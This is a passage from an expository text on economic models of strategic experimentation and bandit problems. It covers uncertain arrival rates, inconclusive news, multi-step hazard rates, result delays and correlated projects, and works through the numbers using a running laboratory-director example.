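With a = 1 and b = 10, the expected rate starts at 0.1 with a variance of 0.01. The running example, where the rate is 0.2 or zero with equal probability, starts with the same mean and variance. The table shows how the expected rate changes in these two cases and in the case with a fast and a slow rate.

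| Silent years | Rate 0.2 if good | Rate 0.05 or 0.35 if good | Gamma prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.034 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| 50 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 0.017 |

In the standard model, the arrival rate is either 0.2 or zero, so fifty years without news nearly rule out 0.2 and leave only zero. The gamma prior always includes a lower positive rate that fits the lack of news reasonably well, so the estimated rate falls slowly.

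This makes a large difference to how long a firm should persist. Moscarini and Squintani (2010), in *Competitive experimentation with private information*, show that once a firm's rival has left, the firm should quit when the prize times the expected hazard rate has fallen to the yearly cost. The discount rate does not matter, because the firm compares this moment's cost with this moment's chance of the prize. For a firm that is alone from the start and has no private information, the gamma prior gives a quitting time of

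a × (prize ÷ yearly cost) − b

If the prize is worth 30 years' costs, a firm with the gamma prior quits after 20 years and a firm with the running example's prior quits after 8. If the prize doubles, they quit after 50 and 12 years. Eight years without news have a probability of 0.56 under the gamma prior and 0.60 under the other, so the evidence barely helps to decide between the priors. With the original prize, a firm that has waited eight years therefore still cannot tell whether it should leave now or stay another 12 years.

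In the 2007 paper, Moscarini and Squintani write that a higher prior variance makes a firm stay longer, because it raises the option value of experimenting. For a firm on its own, the formula above implies the opposite, provided that the average rate is held fixed and is high enough to make starting worthwhile. With an average of 0.1 and a prize worth 30 years' costs, a firm stays 20 years if the variance is 0.01 but 80 years if it is 0.0025. Under a gamma prior, the expected rate falls at a speed equal to its variance, so a firm that is less sure of the rate quits sooner. A firm that was certain of the rate would never quit, because going without a success would not change its estimate. The option value argument fails here because the race ends with the first success, so a firm that discovers its project is fast has no further use for it.

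### When bad projects also produce successes

If a project can pay out more than once, a success is also a reason to stay with it. In Keller and Rady's 2010 model, bad projects pay out too, but at a lower rate than good ones, and the agent knows both rates. Each payout multiplies the odds that the project is good by the ratio of the higher rate to the lower one. Between payouts, the odds fall at a speed determined by the difference between the two rates.

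Suppose a right idea still produces results worth 15 each at a rate of 0.2 a year, but a wrong idea now also produces them by luck, at a rate of 0.02 a year. A wrong idea is worth 0.3 a year instead of nothing. One result multiplies the odds that the idea is right by ten, so a director who started at even odds now believes in it with probability 0.91 rather than with certainty. It would take 12.8 years without another result to bring the director back to even odds.

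Keller and Rady's formula for the cutoff of an agent working alone is

p* = u(s − w) / ((u + 1)(g − s) + u(s − w))

where w is the yearly payoff of a bad project. Writing K for the low rate, u is the positive solution of

r + K − u(L − K) = K × (K/L)^u

When K and w are zero, u equals r/L and the formula reduces to the standard model's formula. In the example, u is 0.64 and the cutoff is 0.120, a little below the original 1/7.

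Two opposing changes produce this figure. She now loses less by pursuing the wrong idea, which lowers the cutoff. If that idea yielded its 0.3 a year without her seeing it, and breakthroughs were still conclusive, the cutoff would fall to 0.104. The ambiguity of the news raises it to 0.120, because a result that may be luck is worth less to her than proof.

If nothing happens, the director leaves after 11.1 years. If she gets a result just before that, she stays at least another 12.8 years. If her idea is wrong, she eventually leaves because lucky results are too rare to keep her belief up, but this takes 14.9 years on average, compared with exactly nine in the standard model. If her idea is right, the chance that she ever abandons it is 14 percent. The standard model's formula for this chance still holds because her belief still falls gradually to the cutoff and never jumps below it. Inconclusive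 news does harm here by keeping her on a bad project longer when she gets occasional lucky results, but it does not make her abandon more good ones.

### More than two possible rates

When there are many possible rates, news is inconclusive and payoffs are discounted, the agent has to track a whole distribution, and formulas like these are hard to obtain. *A new approach to Poissonian two-armed bandit problem* (Kolnogorov, 2019) develops a Bayesian treatment of two projects that both pay out at unknown rates, allowing any prior over the pair of rates.

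Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, found a case with a simple answer. The risky project's average payoff can take finitely many values, and payoffs may come in lumps, in a fluctuating stream or both. The agent does not discount future payoffs, and she tries to minimize the total amount by which she falls short of someone who knows the project's average payoff. She also receives a weak free signal about the project, as a researcher does from other people's publications, so she will eventually learn its average payoff even if she never tries it.

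Three quantities determine what she should do: the safe payoff s, the risky project's expected payoff now, m, and the payoff f that she would expect if someone were about to tell her the truth. Suppose the free signal teaches her at a fraction k of the speed at which she would learn by using the project full time. While she plays safe, she falls short by f − s a year and learns at speed k. While she uses the risky project, she falls short by f − m and learns at speed 1 + k. She should use the project if that costs her less per unit of learning, which is the case when

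(f − s)/(s − m) > k

If m is at least s, she should use it anyway. In the laboratory example, f is 1 + 2p and m is 3p, so she would continue until her belief fell to 0.04 if she had a free signal a tenth as fast as her own work.

This condition contains no arrival rate. If all news, including the free signal, came half as fast, each plan would take twice as long to reach the same state of knowledge and would forgo twice as much reward, so the comparison between them would not change. The rate does matter to an agent who discounts, because slow news delays the rewards of learning and she values later rewards less. The result suggests that the more patient she is, the less a mistaken rate should alter the belief at which she quits, though she still needs the rate to know when she has reached that belief.

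Keller and Rady extend the result to a gamma prior over the rate of payouts. Each payout adds one to the shape a, and each year of use adds one to the scale b. Starting from a = 1 and b = 10, ten years without a payout halve the expected rate to 0.05, and a single payout would then bring it back to 0.1. When the expected rate is low, a higher variance makes experimenting more attractive, because the agent can keep the project if it turns out to pay out often. This option value was missing from the race for a single prize.

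Their framework also covers news whose meaning depends on its size. In one of their examples, a project produces gains or losses of 5 or 10. A good project mostly produces moderate results and averages a gain of 1, while a bad one often produces extreme results and averages a loss of 2. Suppose an agent thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad. If she receives a gain of 10, she should lower her belief that the project is good to 0.25, because a bad project produces that gain three times as often. A loss of 5 should instead raise her belief to 0.75.

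### A wrong approach or a hard problem

*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who is looking for a single breakthrough and can come up with a new approach at any time, at a fixed cost. Each approach is either valid or flawed, independently of the others. A valid approach leads to success at a constant rate, which is high if the problem is easy and low if it is hard. The solver does not know how hard the problem is, so a lack of success may mean that the approach is flawed or that the problem is hard.

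If the solver knows the difficulty, she never returns to an approach she has given up. She learns nothing about it from failing with later approaches, so her reason for giving it up still holds. Wu shows that if she does not know the difficulty, the best policy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to old ones.

Suppose, for example, that the rate is equally likely to be 0.35 or 0.05 and that each approach has an even chance of being valid. After five fruitless years on one approach, the solver's belief that it is valid has fallen to 0.32. She then spends five fruitless years on another. Her belief in the first approach rises to 0.35, even though she has done no more work on it, because the second failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard, and five years without success are weaker evidence against an approach when the problem is hard. The second failure still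 lowers the expected success rate of the first approach by 8 percent, but it lowers that of an approach she has yet to think of by 17 percent. Returning to the first approach therefore becomes more attractive relative to thinking of a new one.

Wu proves that the solver should rank her existing approaches by how much effort she has already spent on them, and that over time she should put more effort into them before looking for another. Once she has spent as much effort on her latest approach as on the earlier ones, she works further on all of them before she looks for the next. In an earlier model by Christoph Carnehl and Johannes Schneider, people also return to their original idea, but they do so because a deadline is approaching. Wu's model has no deadline, and the solver goes back because of what she has learned about the problem.

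## When news does not arrive at a constant rate

In Wu's model, a valid approach succeeds at a constant rate that depends on how hard the problem is, which the solver does not know. The standard model also assumes a constant rate for a good project. An agent who is unsure of a constant rate faces a different problem from one whose project becomes more likely to produce news as the work proceeds.

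### What a constant rate asserts

If a good project produces news at a constant rate, the waiting time has an exponential distribution. In the running example, 18 percent of right ideas produce a breakthrough in their first year, 18 percent of the remaining ones do so in their second, and so on. Five percent succeed within three months of starting. A right idea that has had ten years of work is no closer to its breakthrough than a new one. Hu and Zou describe such experiments as memoryless and adopt the assumption as standard in *Optimal Allocation Strategies in a Discrete-Time Exponential Bandit Problem* (2024), a version of their work on divisible effort.

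A constant rate is a reasonable assumption when the work is many separate attempts with the same small chance of success, such as testing compounds picked at random from a large collection. It is much less reasonable when later work builds on earlier work. Boyarchenko, in *Strategic Experimentation with Erlang Bandits*, calls the constant rate convenient but "not very realistic". A lender who thinks a borrower will probably default doesn't expect it the day after making the loan, and most defaults follow a series of missed payments. Sponsors of a research project seldom expect immediate success, even when they are very confident in the project, and a positive result may have to be replicated before it is accepted. Disasters can also have a long history. BP's Deepwater Horizon accident in 2010 came after explosions and fires at the company's Grangemouth site in Scotland between 1987 and 2001.

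### A breakthrough that takes two steps

Boyarchenko's alternative is to let news require two steps, each of which happens at a constant rate, while the agent sees only the second. The total wait then has an Erlang distribution, which gives the model its name. Suppose that a right idea in the director's laboratory completes each step at a rate of 0.4 a year, so that a breakthrough takes five years on average, as before. A wrong idea never completes either step. The payoffs are the same as in the running example, and the director still cannot see them until news comes. For a right idea,

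chance of t silent years = (1 + 0.4t) × exp(−0.4t)

hazard rate after t silent years = 0.4 × 0.4t/(1 + 0.4t)

The fraction 0.4t/(1 + 0.4t) is the probability that the hidden first step is complete. It is zero at the start, one half after 2.5 years and 0.78 after nine. The hazard rate therefore rises from zero toward 0.4, which is twice the constant rate in the standard model.

The director does not know whether the idea is right, so the rate at which she expects news is this hazard rate multiplied by her belief that it is right. As years pass without news, the hazard rate rises and her belief falls. If she starts at even odds, the expected rate rises from zero to a peak of 0.087 per year after 3.2 years, then declines.

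She compares the same quantities as before when she decides whether to leave. With belief p and hazard rate h, another moment on the doubtful line costs her 1 − 3p a year and brings news worth 20 at the rate ph, so she leaves when

1 − 3p = 20ph

From a prior of 0.5, this happens after 9.1 years, when her belief has fallen to 0.11. With a constant rate, she left after 9.0 years at a belief of 0.14. She now abandons 12 percent of right ideas instead of 17 percent, and her plan is worth 1.65 instead of 1.64. For about the first six years, silence is weaker evidence against the idea than with a constant rate, because few right ideas have had time to produce anything. After that, it is stronger. If every right idea took exactly five years, she could leave after five years without abandoning a right one, and her plan would be worth 1.80.

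The two-step wait has more effect on whether she should start. The table shows the lowest belief at which a trial of each length is worth running, assuming she plans to return to the reliable line if no news has arrived by the end.

| Length of trial | One step at rate 0.2 | Two steps at rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 1 year | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 3.5 years | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 10 years | 0.25 | 0.25 |

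With a constant rate, shorter trials are worth running at lower beliefs, and the required belief falls to the cutoff of 1/7 as the length shrinks toward zero. With two steps, a very short trial gives almost no information, because the project almost never completes both steps in so little time. As the length shrinks, the required belief therefore rises toward the myopic cutoff of one third, where the trial has no expected loss. The best trial for a doubtful director lasts 3.5 years and is worth running if her prior is at least 0.20. If she starts at 0.20 and no news arrives, her belief is 0.13 when she abandons the project.

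In the standard model, 1/7 was both the lowest belief at which she should start and the belief at which she should leave. Here the two differ because she makes progress that she can't see. Suppose she began at even odds and her belief has fallen to 0.15 after 7.9 years. If the idea is right, she has probably completed the first step, so the chance of news is worth 0.91 a year to her, while staying costs 0.55. A newcomer with the same belief should not start. When the rate was unknown, the newcomer instead had the better reason to work on the project.

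The standard model's test of looking one moment ahead also fails. A director with a prior of 0.25 would lose by spending a moment on the doubtful line, because no news can arrive in that moment. If she stayed away for that reason, she would forgo a five-year plan worth 1.08.

If the director could see when the first step was complete, the standard model would apply again, with a rate of 0.4. A wrong idea never completes that step, so seeing it completed would show that the idea is right. She could leave after 5.8 years without news, and the plan would be worth 1.72 instead of 1.65. This is a reason to divide a long project so that its intermediate results are visible, provided that only a sound project can produce them.

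Assuming a constant rate of 0.2 when news actually takes two steps does the most harm to agents who are barely willing to try. With a prior of 0.5, the agent loses practically nothing, since she leaves at almost the right time. With a prior of 0.25, she leaves after 3.5 years instead of five and loses about 1 percent. With a prior of 0.18, she starts a project she should not have started and leaves after 1.4 years, which is too short a time to learn much, so her expected payoff is 0.97 instead of 1.

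### Leaving before anything has gone wrong

In the bad-news version of the standard model, an agent who has started a project never leaves it until bad news arrives. Boyarchenko shows that with two hidden steps, she may leave before any bad news arrives, while her opinion of the project is still improving.

In this model, the project pays a steady, visible income until it fails. Only a bad project fails, and it does so after two hidden steps, at a cost to the agent. An agent who leaves the project cannot return. Boyarchenko analyzes two agents who can learn from each other's failures, but once one has left, the other faces a single-agent problem.

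Suppose the doubtful line pays 3 a year until an accident, and the director thinks it equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A dangerous line has its accident after two steps, each occurring at a rate of 0.4 a year. The accident costs 50, and afterward the director works on the reliable line for 1 a year. Staying on the doubtful line earns her an extra 2 a year, so considering only the present moment, she breaks even when the expected accident rate is 2 ÷ 50 = 0.04 a year.

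On the first day the expected rate is zero, so she starts. She would start even if she were almost certain the line was dangerous. After about eight months the expected rate reaches 0.04 and she leaves, although nothing has gone wrong. This plan is worth 1.06 a year. Staying until an accident happened, if it ever did, would be worth only 0.76, because the most dangerous years are still ahead. With a constant rate of 0.2 she would never have started, because she would have faced the greatest danger on the first day.

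How long she stays depends on the cost of an accident:

- At a cost of 20, the expected rate never reaches the critical level of 0.1, and she stays until there is an accident.
- At a cost of 30, the expected loss from accidents exceeds 2 a year between 1.4 and 6.0 years after the start. She stays through this period anyway, because a line that survives it is probably safe and will pay her for a long time.
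- Above a cost of about 40, riding out the danger is no longer worthwhile, and she leaves as soon as the expected rate reaches the critical level.

A cutoff belief cannot describe this behavior. When the director leaves after eight months, her belief that the line is safe is 0.507, slightly higher than when she started. Boyarchenko therefore states the rule in terms of a critical rate of news. In the standard model, the expected rate of accidents is the probability that the project is bad multiplied by a constant, so a critical rate and a critical belief are the same rule. With two steps, the expected rate also depends on how far a bad project is likely to have advanced toward failure.

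When the news is good, the critical rate works in the opposite direction. An agent who pays a steady cost to pursue a prize never quits while the expected rate of success is rising, and quits when it falls to the critical level. If that level is again 0.04 and she starts at even odds, she quits after 8.5 years. Boyarchenko points out that experimentation can therefore last longer with good news than with bad news.

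A critical rate is enough here because income before any news is the same whether the project is good or bad. In the two-step breakthrough example, the director's expected payoff also falls as her belief falls, so she has to track both the belief and the rate.

### When delay is worth its cost

In *The Virtues of Hesitation*, Khan and Stinchcombe (2015) derive a general rule for when to act if the hazard rate changes over time. They distinguish deciding how long to search from deciding how long to put off an expensive precaution. The cost of continuing a search is certain but the benefit is not, so the searcher should stop only when the hazard rate of success is low enough and falling. Someone who puts off a precaution is sure of the benefit but not of the cost, and should act when the hazard rate of disaster is high enough and rising.

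For a search that costs c a year, with a fallback worth s a year and a success worth g a year, the condition for stopping is

hazard rate = r(c + s)/(g − s)

The hazard rate here is the searcher's overall one, which allows for the possibility that there is nothing to find. In the online appendix, Khan and Stinchcombe derive the condition by differentiating the expected payoff from stopping at a given date with respect to that date. The derivative is positive when the hazard rate is above the critical level and negative when it is below. A date at which the hazard rate rises through the critical level therefore satisfies the same equation but is a local minimum of the payoff.

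Suppose the director's doubtful line yields nothing until its breakthrough and 3 a year afterward, and that she gives up nothing else by searching. The critical hazard rate is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.05. With two steps and a prior of 0.5, the hazard rate rises above this level after about ten months and falls below it after 7.5 years. If she quit after ten months, she would expect 0.96, less than the 1 she could have had by never starting, because she would have gone through the unproductive early period and left just as the work was becoming worthwhile. If she quit after 7.5 years, she would expect 1.14.

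Which plans can be best depends on how the hazard rate changes over time. If it is constant, as it is for a project already known to be good, the agent learns nothing by waiting, and Khan and Stinchcombe find that she should either act at once or never. In the good-news standard model, her overall hazard rate falls along with her belief, which gives her a reason to quit later. The hazard rate also falls if she searches the most promising places first or is uncertain about the arrival rate. Whatever the cause, the same hazard rate at every date calls for the same action.

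The hazard rate can also rise throughout a search. A prospector thinks there is an even chance that a deposit lies under one of ten equally likely plots, and she can dig one plot a year. Her chance of finding it is 1 in 20 in the first year. After nine empty plots, her belief that there is a deposit has fallen to 1 in 11, but if there is one, it must be under the last plot, so her chance of finding it in the tenth year is also 1 in 11. She has more reason to dig in the last year than in the first, even though her belief is well below the standard model's cutoff of 1 in 7.

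Some searches begin with the easy places and end with a thorough check of everything that remains. The hazard rate then falls at first and rises later, like the failure rate of machines that tend to break down when new or worn out. The searcher must compare quitting early with continuing to the end. Khan and Stinchcombe also find that when a searcher can scan quickly before turning to a slower method, a less patient one should spend longer on the quick scan, in the hope of an early result.

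The main example of a precaution is an evacuation before a hurricane. Waiting has some value because evacuating is expensive and the storm may turn away, but an evacuation that starts too late is useless. If the danger rises and then passes, the best plan is either to evacuate while it is still rising or not to evacuate at all.

Hidden steps can represent more than two-stage research. Khan and Stinchcombe note that a suitable network of unobserved steps, each with a constant rate, can approximate any pattern of waiting times as closely as one likes. The steps can therefore have constant rates even when the project as a whole does not, but the agent has to know how the steps are connected.

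### Results that appear after a delay

In the two-step example, progress stops when the director stops working. In other cases, the work is finished but its result is not yet available. A trial may enroll its last patient years before anyone knows whether the treatment helped, and a space probe may take a decade to reach its target. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) studies such delays in a model where every result appears after a fixed lag. Each unit of investment has a cost, a feasible innovation produces successes at a constant rate, and only the first success earns a prize.

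The lag makes it harder to justify starting. A single investor should invest only if the probability that the innovation is feasible exceeds

(cost ÷ arrival rate) × exp(r × lag)

for a prize of 1. At a discount rate of 0.1, a lag of 7.3 years roughly doubles the required probability.

The lag also changes how investment should proceed once it has begun. Klein and colleagues first consider a single funding agency that pays for all the research and receives the prize. Without a lag, the agency should fund the work fully until its belief falls to the cutoff, then stop for good. With any positive lag, funding should instead fall and rise in waves.

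The reason is that recent work may already have succeeded without anyone knowing. Suppose that results take two years to appear and that a feasible innovation produces successes at a rate of 0.2 a year. After the first two years of full-time work, there is a 33 percent chance that a feasible innovation has already produced a success that has not yet been reported, in which case any further work would be wasted. If the agency cuts back for a while, it can see the earlier results before it pays for more work. If they contain no success, the agency becomes more pessimistic about the innovation, but it also runs less risk of paying twice for the same discovery, and this can be enough to make more funding worthwhile. Stopping permanently at the cutoff cannot be best, because the agency could do better by moving a little of its last spending to a date after the outstanding results are in.

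The fluctuations can be sharper when separate investors compete for the prize, because each fears that someone who invested earlier has already won. In one of the paper's examples, the innovation has a prior probability of 0.4, investment costs 0.2, the arrival rate is 0.7 and the lag is one year. By the paper's formula, nobody invests for about half the time. If the investors are unsure how long the lag is, breaks in investment can still occur, but they become shorter and eventually end.

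Klein and colleagues illustrate the investor's problem with the search for planets outside the solar system. Several teams had been looking since the 1970s. Michel Mayor began building a new instrument in 1990, and Didier Queloz joined him as a doctoral student in 1992. By then, years of failed searches had made success look less likely, but they had also discouraged rivals. Mayor and Queloz found a planet in 1995 and shared in the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics for it.

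### How long real waits last

Data on how long good projects take to produce news would help test the exponential assumption. Records of drug development come close, because they cover drugs that eventually succeeded. Klein and colleagues cite a median of 7.3 years from the first human trial to marketing authorization, with a range from 8 months to 18.6 years.

An exponential distribution with that median would put 6 percent of drugs below 8 months and 17 percent above 223. If the median and the range describe similar drugs, it is hard to explain why none fell in either group. A wait of two equal steps would put about 8 percent outside the range, and a wait of four equal steps about 2 percent. One would expect several steps, since a drug goes through successive trials and then a regulator's review. The upper end of the range is less informative than the lower, because records of past approvals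 leave out drugs that will be approved later.

Hu and Zou name the search for proofs of major conjectures as another use of the memoryless model. The waits for such proofs vary widely. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists four conjectures that mathematicians proved between 1962 and 1973. The Adams conjecture had been open for 8 years, the Weil conjectures for 24, the Burnside conjecture for 60 and the Heawood conjecture for 78. But a list of solved problems makes waits look shorter than they are, because it omits problems that are still open.

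In 2010 *New Scientist* published a forecast with this weakness. Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the waiting times of 18 solved problems to estimate a chance of about 50 percent that someone would settle the P versus NP problem, a central question about the limits of computation, by 2024. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, tried to improve on this by including open problems. They took 144 conjectures from a Wikipedia list, of which 60 had been settled by January 2012 and 84 were still open.

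Hisano and Sornette also had to account for mathematicians posing new conjectures at a rate that rose by about 2 percent a year, roughly in line with the world's population. Most conjectures on the list are therefore fairly young, and a wait of 150 years can appear only among the few posed before 1862. They simulated lists that grew in this way and looked for the distribution of waiting times that best reproduced the real list.

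An exponential distribution with a rate of 0.01 a year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted reasonably well, apart from about half a dozen solved conjectures. Three other distributions fitted about as well, and there were too few data to choose between them. One of the three was a lognormal distribution. With the values that Hisano and Sornette report, its hazard rate rises from almost zero to 1.2 percent a year after about 25 years, then falls to 0.9 percent after a century and 0.6 percent after two centuries. Their data are consistent both with a constant rate and with the rise and fall that hidden steps and uncertainty about a problem's difficulty would produce.

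The fit also gives little information about the early years, where the two-step and one-step models differ most. Wikipedia's list probably omits many conjectures that mathematicians settled quickly, since problems often become famous by staying unsolved. Hisano and Sornette therefore removed all waits of less than 20 years before fitting the distributions, which left 42 solved conjectures and 80 open ones. They concluded that the changing number of mathematicians and the gaps in the list hide the true distribution. Using the exponential distribution and allowing for the growing number of mathematicians, they estimated a 41 percent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. It was still open at the end of that year, which was the more likely outcome under their forecast.

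## When projects are correlated

Hidden steps and delays change what we can infer about a project from silence on it. Silence on one project can also be evidence about others. Wu's solver, for example, became more confident in her first approach after a second one failed. The standard model and the Gittins theorem both assume that projects have no such links.

Suppose the director has two doubtful lines, A and B, each like the one in the running example, as well as the reliable one. She works on A for 3.5 years and hears nothing. This halves the weight of every possibility in which A is right. Her new belief in B depends on how the two lines are related:

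- If they are independent, A falls to one third and B stays at 0.5.
- If exactly one of them is right, the weights of A and B go from 0.5 each to 0.25 and 0.5. A falls to one third and B rises to two thirds.
- If they share a cause, such as a theory that both rely on, they will usually be right or wrong together. Suppose both are right with probability 0.4, both are wrong with probability 0.4, and each is right alone with probability 0.1. After the silence, the weights are 0.2 for both, 0.05 for A alone, 0.1 for B alone and 0.4 for neither, or 0.75 in total. A falls to one third again, and B falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.75 = 0.4.

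### The order of work and the time to give up

The director needs only one right line, since a second would add nothing to her 3 a year. She therefore wants her first success as early as possible. If the lines share a cause, the chance that she has had no success after a years on A and b years on B is

0.4 + 0.4 × exp(−0.2(a + b)) + 0.1 × exp(−0.2a) + 0.1 × exp(−0.2b)

For a given a + b, this chance is lowest when a and b are equal, so she should alternate between the lines in short spells. She should also do this if the lines are independent or if exactly one is right, but the correlation affects how much alternating matters. After 3.5 years on A without news, B is twice as likely as A to produce news in the next month if exactly one line is right, but only a fifth more likely with a shared cause. If the lines were certain to be right or wrong together, she could work on them in any order.

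Correlation has a larger effect on when she gives up on both lines. As before, she compares the cost and benefit of continuing for another moment, and she stops when her belief in each line has fallen to 1/7.

| How A and B are related | Belief in B after 3.5 silent years on A | Silent years before leaving both | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is right | 0.67 | never leaves | 2.25 |
| Independent | 0.50 | 17.9 | 1.90 |
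| Shared cause | 0.40 | 11.5 | 1.73 |
| Both right or both wrong | 0.33 | 9.0 | 1.64 |

If exactly one line is right, her belief in each stays near one half as long as she alternates, so she never has a reason to return to the reliable line. With a shared cause, each year without news on either line lowers her belief in both. If she worked only on A and gave up on it after nine years, her belief in B would have fallen to 0.29, and she would give B only 4.4 years, half of what she would give an independent line. If the two lines are certain to be right or wrong together, her value is the same as with one doubtful line.

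### Why no project can be scored alone

The standard formula gives line B an initial Gittins index of 2.25. After 3.5 years of work on A without news, it gives B an index of 2.57 if exactly one line is right and 2.0 if they share a cause, even though the director has not worked on B. Weber's proof therefore fails, because work on A changes the charges on B.

Recalculating every index whenever her beliefs change would not solve the problem, because a project's index includes the value of what she may learn about that project but not about the others. Suppose A is a small pilot version of B, so that both are right or both are wrong. If they are right, A yields 0.9 a year, less than the reliable line, but produces news at a rate of 1 a year. Her belief that they are right is 0.1. Under an index rule, she would never choose A, whose index cannot exceed 0.9, and would not choose B either, since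 her belief is below the cutoff of 1/7. Yet by working on A she gives up 0.91 a year in expected payoff and gets news worth 20 at an expected rate of 0.1 a year, an expected gain of 2 a year. She should run the pilot for up to nine and a half months and move to B if it succeeds.

The economist Martin Weitzman solved the problem of opening boxes with independent prizes in 1979. As Malladi, Martínez-Marquina and Morozov (2026) recount in *Space Exploration*, he warned that without independence the best strategy "could be very complicated", because opening a box would also give the searcher information about the unopened ones. But economists and statisticians have solved several cases in which the correlation has a simple form.

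### Two known qualities in an unknown order

A doctor has two treatments and knows that one cures 70 percent of patients and the other 30 percent, but not which is which. In 1962 Dorian Feldman showed that the doctor should always use the treatment that currently looks better, as if each patient were the last. The result holds for any two payoff distributions and any fixed number of trials. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2024) restate it in *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on Feldman's Two-Armed Bandit Problem*.

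With these cure rates, a recovery on the first treatment multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 7/3, and so does a failure on the second. Both treatments are therefore equally informative, so the doctor may as well use the one with the higher expected payoff. This argument does not apply directly to cure rates of 70 and 50 percent, because a recovery on the first treatment then multiplies the odds by 1.4 and a failure on the second by 1.67. According to Chen and colleagues, Bradt, Johnson and Karlin had proved the result for cure rates that add up to one, conjectured it for all others and checked it for up to eight trials. Feldman proved the conjecture.

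Rodman (1978) extended Feldman's result to more than two projects in *On the Many-armed Bandit Problem*. Chen and colleagues extended it to agents who care about something other than the average total. They proved that the myopic rule stays optimal if and only if the agent would choose the better distribution for a single trial, however much she already had. The rule therefore also maximizes the doctor's chance of curing at least a target number of patients.

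The symmetry between the two possibilities is essential. *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (Kelley, 1974) allows any two possible pairs of success rates and finds the conditions under which the myopic rule is still best. The standard model also has two possible worlds, but the myopic rule is not optimal because only the risky project provides information. *Further Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem* (Keener, 1985) shows that with two possible worlds and an unlimited future, the best policy still has a single cutoff belief, although it need not be the myopic one. *A Note on the Two Dependent Bernoulli Arms* (Cha and Lee, 2002) reports that the myopic rule is generally not optimal with more than two possible worlds.

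### One good project among two

Klein and Rady (2010), in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, study two players who each have a safe project and a risky one, and who know that exactly one of the risky projects is good. In their example, one drug company believes that a virus causes a disease and another believes that a bacterium does. Each sees all of the other's actions and results. If only one company tests its hypothesis and has no success, both companies come to think the other hypothesis is more likely. If both test and neither succeeds, the lack of success counts equally against both hypotheses, so their beliefs do not change.

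Klein and Rady first ask how a planner would maximize the companies' total payoff. With the payoffs of the running example, both companies should work on their hypotheses as long as the probability that the virus is responsible is between 3/11 and 8/11. Outside this range, only the company with the likelier hypothesis should work. A company on its own would continue until its belief fell to 1/7, but the planner withdraws it at 3/11 because its news is worth less while the other company is also working. A breakthrough would raise a lone company's payoff from 1 to 3 a year. With both companies working, it would raise their total from 3.67 to 4 a year, since they could already expect to learn the answer soon.

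If the reliable project pays more than 2.25, the planner should instead treat the two companies as separate problems. When the safe payoff is that high, a company gives up while it still thinks its own hypothesis is more likely than not. The other hypothesis has become more plausible by then, but not enough to be worth testing.

Klein and Rady also study what happens when each company pursues its own interest. If a good risky project pays more than twice as much as the safe one, each company works on its hypothesis exactly when the current expected payoff justifies it, which here means when it thinks the hypothesis has at least a one-third chance of being right. To see why, suppose the other company is working. If a company's own hypothesis is wrong, it will learn this from the other's success, whether or not it works itself. Its own success would only lead it to continue what it was already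 doing, so it gains nothing from the information its work produces. The companies still find the right answer eventually, because they can't both be pessimistic enough to stop at the same time.

That conclusion depends on one of the two hypotheses being right. Both companies could be wrong, since the disease might have a genetic cause. Klein and Rady show that one company's failure then makes the other more confident in its own hypothesis but also raises the probability that neither will succeed. Suppose a single director alternates between two lines, each right with probability 0.4, and neither is right with probability 0.2. She should give up on both after 23 years without news, whereas she would never give up if she knew that one was right.

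Francetich (2015), in *Managing Multiple Research Projects*, gives both projects to one decision maker, who can run them at the same time if she pays for each. Francetich shows that the decision maker's problem has the same mathematical form as the planner's problem in Klein and Rady. Suppose the director has no reliable line, and each doubtful line costs 1 a year to run. If she starts with a belief of 0.9 in A, she should work on A alone for 6.1 years, by which time her belief in A has fallen to 8/11. She should then add B without dropping A.

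She keeps paying for A when she adds B, even though A has not yet succeeded, because A is still more likely to succeed than B. While both run without a success, her beliefs don't change, so she keeps both until one succeeds. At even odds, running both is worth 1.67 a year to her, compared with 1.25 if she could run only one at a time.

If each line costs 2.4 a year, she never runs both. Starting from a belief of 0.7 in A, she works on it for 2.8 years and stops when her belief falls to 0.57. Her belief in B has by then risen from 0.3 to 0.43, but she does not try it. She abandons both projects even though she knows one of them is good, because finding out which would cost more than it is worth.

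According to Francetich, if a project disappears when a decision maker sets it aside, as when a rejected job applicant finds work elsewhere, she needs to be surer of one project before she starts with it alone. If she can't tell which of two projects produced a success, she can learn only by running them separately. With more than two projects and exactly one good one, Francetich conjectures that she should add them one at a time as she becomes less sure. Francetich doubts that anyone can work out the best policy for richer kinds of correlation. If the decision maker keeps trying bad projects, she eventually recognizes them, but nothing corrects her mistake if she drops a good one too early. Francetich therefore suggests that she reconsider abandoned projects from time to time.

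### Many options in a row

Often the options form a range, and similar options have similar payoffs. When a company tests one dose of a drug, it also learns about slightly higher and lower doses. Economists usually model the range as a line along which the payoff follows a Brownian motion, a continuous path that moves up and down at random. An option close to a known one has almost the same payoff, and uncertainty about an option's payoff grows with its distance from the known one.

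Callander (2011) introduced a model of this kind in *Searching and Learning by Trial and Error*. Agents choose one after another, and each sees earlier agents' choices and their outcomes. An agent either repeats the best known option or tries a new one. She lives for only one period, so she does not care what later agents could learn from her choice.

The agent may still try something new, because in this model outcomes are better the closer they are to a target. Suppose that each step to the right lowers the outcome by 1 on average and adds 1 to its variance, and that the agent's loss is the square of her distance from the target. The best known option, which is also the furthest right, is 2 above the target, for a loss of 4. An option 1.5 steps further right has an expected outcome 0.5 above the target and a variance of 1.5, so its expected loss is 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, and the agent tries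 it. Once someone finds an outcome less than 0.5 above the target, going further right raises the expected loss, because even a small move adds more variance than it removes in squared expected distance.

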